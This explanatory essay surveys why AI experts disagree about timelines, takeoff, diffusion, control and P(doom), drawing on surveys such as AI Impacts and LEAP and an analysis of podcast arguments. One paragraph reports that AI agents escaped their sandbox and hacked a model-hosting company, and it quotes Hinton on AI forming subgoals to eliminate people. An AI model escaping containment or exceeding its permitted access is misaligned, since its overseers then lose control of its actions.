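# Why experts disagree about AI, and how interests, hopes and fears shape what they claim

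## Who are the experts on AI, and what do they disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. Most current systems use deep learning, in which training on examples adjusts a large network of simple computing units until it does a task well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are networks of this kind trained on huge amounts of text. Companies also run them as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

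The people who know AI best disagree about where it is heading. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for the deep learning research behind today's systems. By the autumn of 2026 Hinton and Bengio were warning of catastrophe, while LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The three work in the same field and share most of the published evidence, so a simple lack of knowledge cannot explain their disagreement. Public debate also mixes at least four disputes, and a person's position in one is a poor guide to their position in the others.

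### Four disputes

Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they usually argue over when it will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, called timelines, are hard to compare because forecasters set the level differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes of systems that can do "most economically valuable work". Other researchers score models on ten mental abilities from psychology, or require a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date moved by 69 years when the question asked about automating all labour instead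 of outperforming people at every task.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses them as examples of short and long timelines, though they are not predicting quite the same event. They would probably still disagree somewhat if they used the same definition, since Sarma and colleagues find substantial disagreement even among forecasters who share definitions and information. Experts also disagree about how fast AI would improve after that, which researchers call the question of takeoff. Some think that if AI systems take over AI research, each generation might build its successor faster, and years of progress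 could shrink to months. Others expect scarce hardware, scarce data and diminishing returns to limit the pace.

A new technology changes little until people use it, and forecasters argue separately about how fast that spread, called diffusion, will happen. Those who expect it to be slow cite American factories, which took two to four decades to turn electric power into sector-wide productivity gains, while those who expect it to be fast cite ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within two months. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, whereas economists forecast when it will show up in output and jobs. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

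Hinton and LeCun also disagree about whether people can keep such systems under control, which neither date settles. Hinton fears that an AI could turn against people without any malice. It works out intermediate goals on the way to the goal it was given, and it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) quotes him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed bad engineering, telling Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Hinton lists the same episode among things that were pure science fiction a few years ago. These views are compatible, since an agent can exploit a leaky sandbox, but the two men disagree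 about whether better sandboxes would still be enough for much more capable systems.

People in the field often summarise this dispute with P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Hinton's is 10 to 20 per cent for extinction within the next few decades, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on his interview with the *Guardian*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, had complained that the figure rests on neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he was not making a prediction. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and said nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. A month earlier he had told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed a reasonable estimate but that nobody knows how to make one, as 凤凰网 reported in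 *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). Huang and Hinton are therefore closer than their quarrel suggests on how little supports the figure, but they disagree about whether to put a number on a danger that nobody can measure.

Amodei raises another objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. If he is right, a P(doom) estimate combines a judgement about the technology with a guess about how people will act, so two people with the same technical views could honestly give very different figures.

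The remaining dispute is over what to do, and it depends on values as well as facts. Amodei and Bengio both regard the danger as serious and want a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio rejects the argument based on the race to build AI and urges researchers to quit frontier companies, including Amodei's.

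### Kinds of expert

No profession has expertise in all four disputes. Academic researchers in machine learning can judge what a method does and where it fails, because they run the experiments, but their training includes little about labour markets or predicting when inventions will arrive. Company staff see models and internal records before outsiders do. The laboratories own the most informative data on how much AI already speeds up AI research, such as logs of code changes, but Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers there have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. Executives also have experience in raising money and running a firm, but those skills are different from prediction.

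Safety researchers test whether models deceive people, evade instructions or help with dangerous tasks. They are the closest to specialists on control, but they can experiment only on existing models, and the dispute is largely about future ones. Economists measure productivity, wages and the adoption of earlier technologies, but none of them has data from an economy with AGI. Social scientists study how institutions adopt a tool and who is worse off as a result, which gives them no special way to tell how far deep learning can go.

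Superforecasters are generalists who, unlike the other groups, qualify through a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. Good Judgment Inc., which maintains the pool, also admits top performers from its open online tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, but it is unknown whether that accuracy carries over to forecasts about an unprecedented technology decades ahead. They do not always expect slower progress than the experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they gave an earlier date than the experts for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks.

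Nobody in any of these groups has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, and nobody could ever score a forecast of human extinction as correct. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared the views of five types of expert in 2025. All five had moved their predicted dates earlier in recent years, and the range of their opinions included AGI before 2030. None of the forecasts seemed especially reliable, so they could neither establish nor rule out AGI that early. Experts can therefore more easily show that an argument about the current state of the technology is wrong than confirm a predicted date.

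### The main camps

People with similar backgrounds, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. To explain why, Sarma and colleagues look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. They find three behind the forecasts: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough to reach AGI, how quickly AGI would come into wide use, and how quickly capability would grow once machines reach human level.

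Their answers yield three types of forecaster. Scaling maximalists think that more computing power, with modest improvements in method, will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think AGI can build on deep learning but will also need new ideas. The optimists among them expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, and the doubters in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for the technology but doubt that it will quickly transform the economy, which they expect to happen in the 2040s or later. Language models drafted most of the RAND study under the direction of researchers who checked it. Its typology is an aid to reading and isn't based on a survey of how many people fit each type. It also sorts people mainly by the dates they predict, so it has no natural place for Hinton and Bengio, whose main concern is control, or for people who disagree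 mainly about regulation. Describing the public debate of late 2026 requires at least six camps.

Some company leaders expect transformative AI soon and call for slower development. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but wrote in September 2026 that developers must still slow the growth of its capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei rejects the label "doomer", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling.

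The starkest warnings come from scientists who are independent of the leading AI companies. In November 2026 Hinton told Kennedy, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026), that AI has "a significant chance" of exterminating humanity and that far too little effort goes into preventing it. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit to catastrophic risks yet offer no convincing technical solutions. He repeated his warning in November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Bengio himself founded LawZero, a non-profit that seeks to build safe AI, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

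LeCun leads the researchers who doubt current methods. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, at his own company, AMI Labs. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that in Seoul in October LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, opposed a slowdown, and said that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large, since much of AI research is mathematics and software. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, goes further than LeCun in doubting deep learning itself, and argued in 2022 that it was hitting a wall. The two also disagree about policy, and Marcus asked the US Senate in 2023 to regulate AI.

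Some experts expect AI to be adopted slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, no matter how quickly the labs advance.

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru focus on the problems AI causes now. In 2021, they and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that use patterns in text to produce fluent language without understanding it. They also warned about the energy these systems use and the prejudices they absorb. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, they replied that talk of AI's imagined future powers distracted from harms it was already causing.

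The last camp opposes regulation. Its best-known figures are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a survey of the camps by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, reports that members of this camp regard technological advance as inevitable and good for society, and accuse those who warn of disaster of fronting for companies that want rules to crush their rivals. AFP also puts LeCun in this camp. That is fair on policy, but it leaves out his disagreement with investors who expect great things from language models, which he considers a dead end.

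### From an interest to a claim

Each camp can point to a motive in the others. Andreessen's allies suspect others of seeking a regulatory advantage, LeCun says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and Amodei's critics call him a hypocrite for building what he warns against. These accusations mix up three ways an interest can shape a claim, each of which leaves different evidence.

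A selection effect is a pattern that comes from who joins a group or is heard in it, rather than from changes of mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 machine learning graduates think an AI catastrophe is likely. When an AI safety institute advertises for staff, 40 of those 100 apply, along with 18 of the other 900. If the institute hires at random from its applicants, about seven in ten of its staff will be worried, compared with one in ten of the graduates. They may all be sincere and careful, and the worried minority of graduates may even be right, perhaps because they had read more on the subject. But the agreement inside the institute adds nothing to the evidence its staff had when they applied, and an outsider who counts heads there will be misled. Asking people for their views before they join would reveal the effect.

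In motivated reasoning, a person weighs evidence, usually without noticing, so that it favours a conclusion he or she wants or needs. For example, an economist whose best-known book predicts that AI will spread slowly might spend a week checking the methods of a study that finds large productivity gains, and discover a real flaw, but cite a study that finds no gains after reading only the summary. The unequal scrutiny creates a bias even though the flaw is real and the economist hasn't lied. Bengio says he did something similar for years, playing down colleagues' warnings and "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the research he loved. His account calls for some caution too, because he has since changed his mind, and explaining his old belief this way makes his new one look better. Better evidence would come from giving people versions of the same study with opposite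 results and comparing how hard they look for faults.

A strategic claim is one that the speaker chooses for its effect on others, whether or not he or she believes it. Suppose an investor privately expects a proposed licensing law to create a few weeks of paperwork for start-ups, but tells a parliamentary committee that it would destroy the industry. Private messages contradicting the testimony would be strong evidence that the claim was strategic, though the law might still be a bad one. A strategic claim need not be a lie. Hinton says he gives his figure of 10 to 20 per cent to make people take a danger seriously, not as a measurement. The figure is strategic in that sense, but he also appears to believe in the danger.

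## How wide is the disagreement when it is measured?

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 are the views of two famous men. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of people can show how common such views are. Hinton's figure is higher than the typical AI researcher's but far from rare, whereas Amodei's date is about two decades earlier than the typical expert's. But small changes in a question's wording also shift the answers by decades, so surveys are better evidence that experts disagree than of what will happen.

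A wide spread of forecasts can come from disagreement between experts, from each expert's own uncertainty, or from both. Two forecasters who each give AGI an even chance by 2050 are uncertain, but they agree. If one is sure that AGI will exist by then and the other is sure that it won't, they disagree and neither is uncertain, yet their average forecast is still 50%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts each made up roughly half of the total variation, so much of the spread would remain even if the experts all agreed.

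### What three groups of experts expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its largest round, held in autumn 2023, with answers from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and her colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 50 per cent date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so 13 years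 of the 14-year shift came between the last two surveys.

Respondents also estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Depending on the version of the question, the median was 5 or 10 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. Estimates like Hinton's are therefore common among researchers, as are much lower ones. Many respondents also had both hopes and fears. While 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

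The 2023 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents, so comparing them can't establish that. AI Impacts' next survey is a closer comparison. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* was published in 2026 but reports answers collected in 2024. That delay matters because the field's combined forecast once moved by thirteen years in a single year.

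The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track such changes monthly. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that began in June 2025 and will run for three years. It includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute words most questions so that later events can show who was right.

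In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

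The words "if that happened" matter, because the 2050 date leaves out the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Someone who held exactly the median views would give AGI only a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and would reach even odds some years later. The years 2039 and 2065 are also easy to misread. They describe how unsure the typical expert is, and say nothing about how far apart the experts are. Other questions show that distance better. In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. (OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.)

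In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. An event counts as a catastrophe only if AI is its direct cause and it kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

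Some disagreement about P(doom) may therefore be disagreement about timelines. Suppose that only those two scenarios were possible, and that two experts accepted the median risk estimate for each. An expert who thought rapid progress 80 per cent likely would put the overall risk at 8.4 per cent, while one who thought it 20 per cent likely would put it at 3.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the experts also expect large benefits from rapid progress, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

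People who work on preventing such disasters give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that can do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

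| Who answered | When | Even chance of human-level AI | Median chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | 2047 for all tasks; 2116 for all occupations | 5 or 10 per cent, for extinction or similar caused by AI |
| LEAP's experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to June 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | 2 per cent (slow progress) or 10 per cent (rapid), for AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 |
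| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 2033 for over 90 per cent of jobs | 25 per cent, for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |

The definitions of disaster don't match. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without mass deaths, or lose a tenth of its members and recover. The safety leaders' question also did not mention AI, although most of them presumably had it in mind. But definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people who worry about AI are much more likely to work on AI safety in the first place. The leaders' median is therefore poor evidence of how worried AI experts are in general.

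The safety leaders disagree widely with each other. The middle half of them put AGI between 2031 and 2036 but gave chances of disaster from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range ran from 5 to 95. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to be more worried, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in dates account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in this group's risk estimates.

Profession explains little on the LEAP panel either. When the institute compared its four kinds of expert, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. This doesn't support the usual picture of sceptical economists and excited technologists. With only about 70 people in each group, though, the comparisons could miss moderate differences. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work for one of five leading AI companies, so the average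 could hide their views. The leaders of those companies do differ from the panel. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, while the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030.

### The same event, 69 years apart

The AI researchers have two dates in the table because Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked one group about high-level machine intelligence, which concerns every task, and another about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.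 The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also showed gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking through real jobs may bring to mind obstacles that people miss when they think about tasks in general. Some people may also have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or forgotten the instruction to ignore adoption. The jobs respondents named as likely to be among the last to go were most often in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own.

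If people reading about tasks forgot physical work, 2047 is too early to be their forecast for all work. If people reading about occupations forecast adoption instead, 2116 is too late to be their forecast of what will be technically possible. Without knowing which happened, we can't tell which date is closer to what researchers believe, or whether they had a settled belief before they saw the question. A newspaper could report either date alone and still quote the survey correctly. The dates are 69 years apart, more than three times the gap between Amodei's 2026 or 2027 and Erdil's 2045.

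Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of reaching a milestone within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. The others estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. For high-level machine intelligence, the chance reached 50 per cent after 34 years with the first method and after 17 with the second. Grace and colleagues could not tell which method was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

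Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls, so other analysts could get different dates from the same replies.

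Comparisons over time are more reliable, provided the wording stays the same. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of earlier rounds, and between 2022 and 2023 the forecast dates for tasks and for occupations both moved much earlier. Even the answer format that produced the later date for high-level machine intelligence put it sooner than the previous year's combined forecast. The wording may bias the answers, but if the bias is similar each time, the change between rounds is still informative.

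LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also track how their disagreement changes. In 2025 and again in 2026, its panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more.

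### Who replies, and what they think they are answering

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15 per cent took part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The objection is serious because even a modest difference in views between respondents and the much larger group of non-respondents could change the result substantially.

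Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Payment and reminders encouraged people to take part whatever their views, and 95 per cent of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The response rate was not unusually low, since a later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a rate of 4 per cent. Grace accepts that safety researchers were probably keener than others to reply, but only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

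Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about those effects. They had little reason to take part out of concern, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5 per cent, so worried activists probably did not produce the headline figure. The 15 per cent who replied may still differ in other ways from the 85 per cent who did not, and some known differences would tend to lower the figure. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, but those who did expected human-level AI earlier and gave higher estimates of risk. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may also contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

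Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey and told *Scientific American* that many of its questions came from the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Grace has replied to complaints of this kind that half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction, and that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes drew similar medians. This is a fair reply to the charge that the survey planted the fear, but it doesn't address Dietterich's wider complaint that asking people how much they worry is no substitute for analysing the risks. Grace largely agrees,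 and treats the answers as rough estimates that call for more careful work.

A median of 5 per cent may also be less informative than it looks, because people who rarely work with small probabilities may write "5 per cent" when they mean "very unlikely". In an experiment the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when they answered with a percentage. It was one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in some number" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. AI researchers are probably more used to probabilities than those respondents were, but the result is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks about small risks in only one way.

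### A share reported as a probability

The institute had trouble with wording too. In LEAP's first wave, it described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. AI would be a useful assistant under slow progress, would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days under rapid progress, and would fall somewhere in between under moderate progress. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow. The institute at first reported the 23 per cent as the average expert's estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

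The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario is different from the probability she gives that scenario. One expert might think there is a 25 per cent chance of unmistakably rapid progress. If she expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it if it doesn't, her best estimate of the share is 30 per cent. A colleague might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 30 per cent of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 30 per cent, although the first gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance and the second gives it none.

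Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* on 25 November 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes so that it could score the forecasts by counting them, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The correction doesn't fix answers from people who misread the question, and at least one superforecaster has admitted misreading it. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher, which might have led people to expect more progress. The institute replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, and that its main findings were based on many other questions.

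For the AGI dates in 2026, panellists gave the *probability* that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This wording separates the share of the panel that agrees from the probability of a majority, but panellists still had to forecast other people's judgement.

### Experts and the public

The public generally expects less from AI than experts do. In LEAP's first three waves, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71 per cent of comparable forecasts and for more in 21 per cent. In 2026 the median expert expected AI to be able to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the median member of the public said 2037. The public also thought a serious accident or attack less likely. The median member of the public gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050,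 compared with 62 per cent for the median expert and 70 per cent for the median superforecaster.

Yet the public is also less hopeful. Some 58 per cent of LEAP's experts and 70 per cent of its superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. The superforecasters were the most optimistic of the three groups about AI's overall effect but also the most likely to expect a serious disaster, so the groups can't be ranked on a single scale from optimist to pessimist.

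How far apart experts and the public seem depends on who counts as the public. The gap is 16 percentage points on LEAP's figures and 39 on the Pew Research Center's. In 2024 Pew asked more than 5,000 American adults and, in a separate survey, about 1,000 AI experts how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts 56 per cent expected a positive effect, almost the same as on the LEAP panel, but among the public only 17 per cent did. LEAP's public group consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, whom the institute reweights to match the American population. Reweighting can correct for age or education, but not for how much people enjoy answering questions about the future. The two years between the surveys and differences in the answer options may also have contributed to the difference.

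## On which beliefs do the opposing sides part?

A survey can show that one expert gives an AI catastrophe a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 1 per cent, but not which belief explains the difference. They might disagree about what AI can do today, what it will do later, what causes what, or how much danger is worth accepting. Evidence can settle only some of these disagreements. Researchers have looked for the beliefs that divide experts in recorded conversations, economic forecasts and questionnaires, and found that experts disagree mostly about what AI will do and what would follow from it, and much less about present facts. There is no agreement on how much of the dispute is about the speed of AI progress.

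### Arguments on a podcast

Lex Fridman, an AI researcher, hosts a podcast on which many of the field's best-known figures have talked for two or three hours each. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse almost 500 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models separately listed each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A third compared the lists with the source and wrote the final version. The models also supplied any premise that an argument needed but the guest had left unstated.

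The scheme has five kinds of premise. A factual premise describes the present or past, such as the claim that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs. A forecast describes the future, and a causal premise links a cause to an effect. An evaluative premise is a judgment that something is good or bad. A definitional premise defines a word, for example by setting out what counts as a relationship.

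Koçak and her colleagues used the models to identify 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, many of them between people who had never met. They then used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and in 82 per cent of pairs the answer was no. For those pairs, the models identified "divergences", meaning incompatible claims about the same proposition, and checked whether each would disappear if the speakers settled one of the others. Those that would remain are the "roots" of the disagreement.

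One pair consists of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put P(doom) at 99 per cent, while LeCun's is below 1 per cent, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven divergences between them, three of which were roots:

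- **A forecast.** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that engineers can add guardrails to systems as smart as a cat before they build smarter ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, eventually modify themselves and fall in with malicious people.
- **A causal claim.** LeCun thinks that if some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance.
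- **A factual claim.** LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy denies that this history applies to mistakes from which nobody recovers.

The other four divergences depend on the forecast. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which became safe over decades of refinement. If the two men agreed on whether AI will develop gradually enough for that, they would have little reason to argue over whether to compare it to a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine.

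People who agree that human extinction is unacceptable can still disagree about how small its probability has to be, and that is partly a question of values. Koçak and colleagues therefore conclude too quickly that Yampolskiy and LeCun have no clash of values because both regard extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy wants a guarantee that lasts for ever, while LeCun wants risks that people can manage. A third person could accept both men's conclusions, just as most passengers accept that airlines manage the risk of a crash but can't rule one out.

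Across all the pairs, the analysis compares the roots of disagreement with the premises the speakers used. If 40 per cent of the premises in two arguments concerned facts, and the roots fell among the premises at random, about 40 per cent of the roots would concern facts. The table gives the actual share of roots of each type in the debates on existential risk, jobs and AI companionship, with the share expected by chance in brackets.

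| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%)* |

*Share of all divergences, not only roots.

In the debate on jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements are about forecasts. Optimists say that earlier machines destroyed many jobs and created more, and pessimists say that this pattern will break once machines can do the thinking too. But Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and what society owes the people harmed by a change that is good on average. Better forecasts would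 not resolve that last disagreement.

Values matter more in the debate on companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, says that conversation with an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the right thing to measure. However, this debate had only 65 opposed conclusions, and the excess of disagreements about values is not statistically significant.

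The low figures for facts need care because a divergence requires two claims about the same proposition. Two guests who cite different true facts therefore don't diverge. LeCun talks about turbojets and Yampolskiy about software bugs, for example, and neither has to deny what the other says. Experts may therefore differ a good deal in which facts they consider important while hardly ever contradicting each other on one. Two doctoral students checked the extraction of 200 of the arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't check the later judgements about roots.

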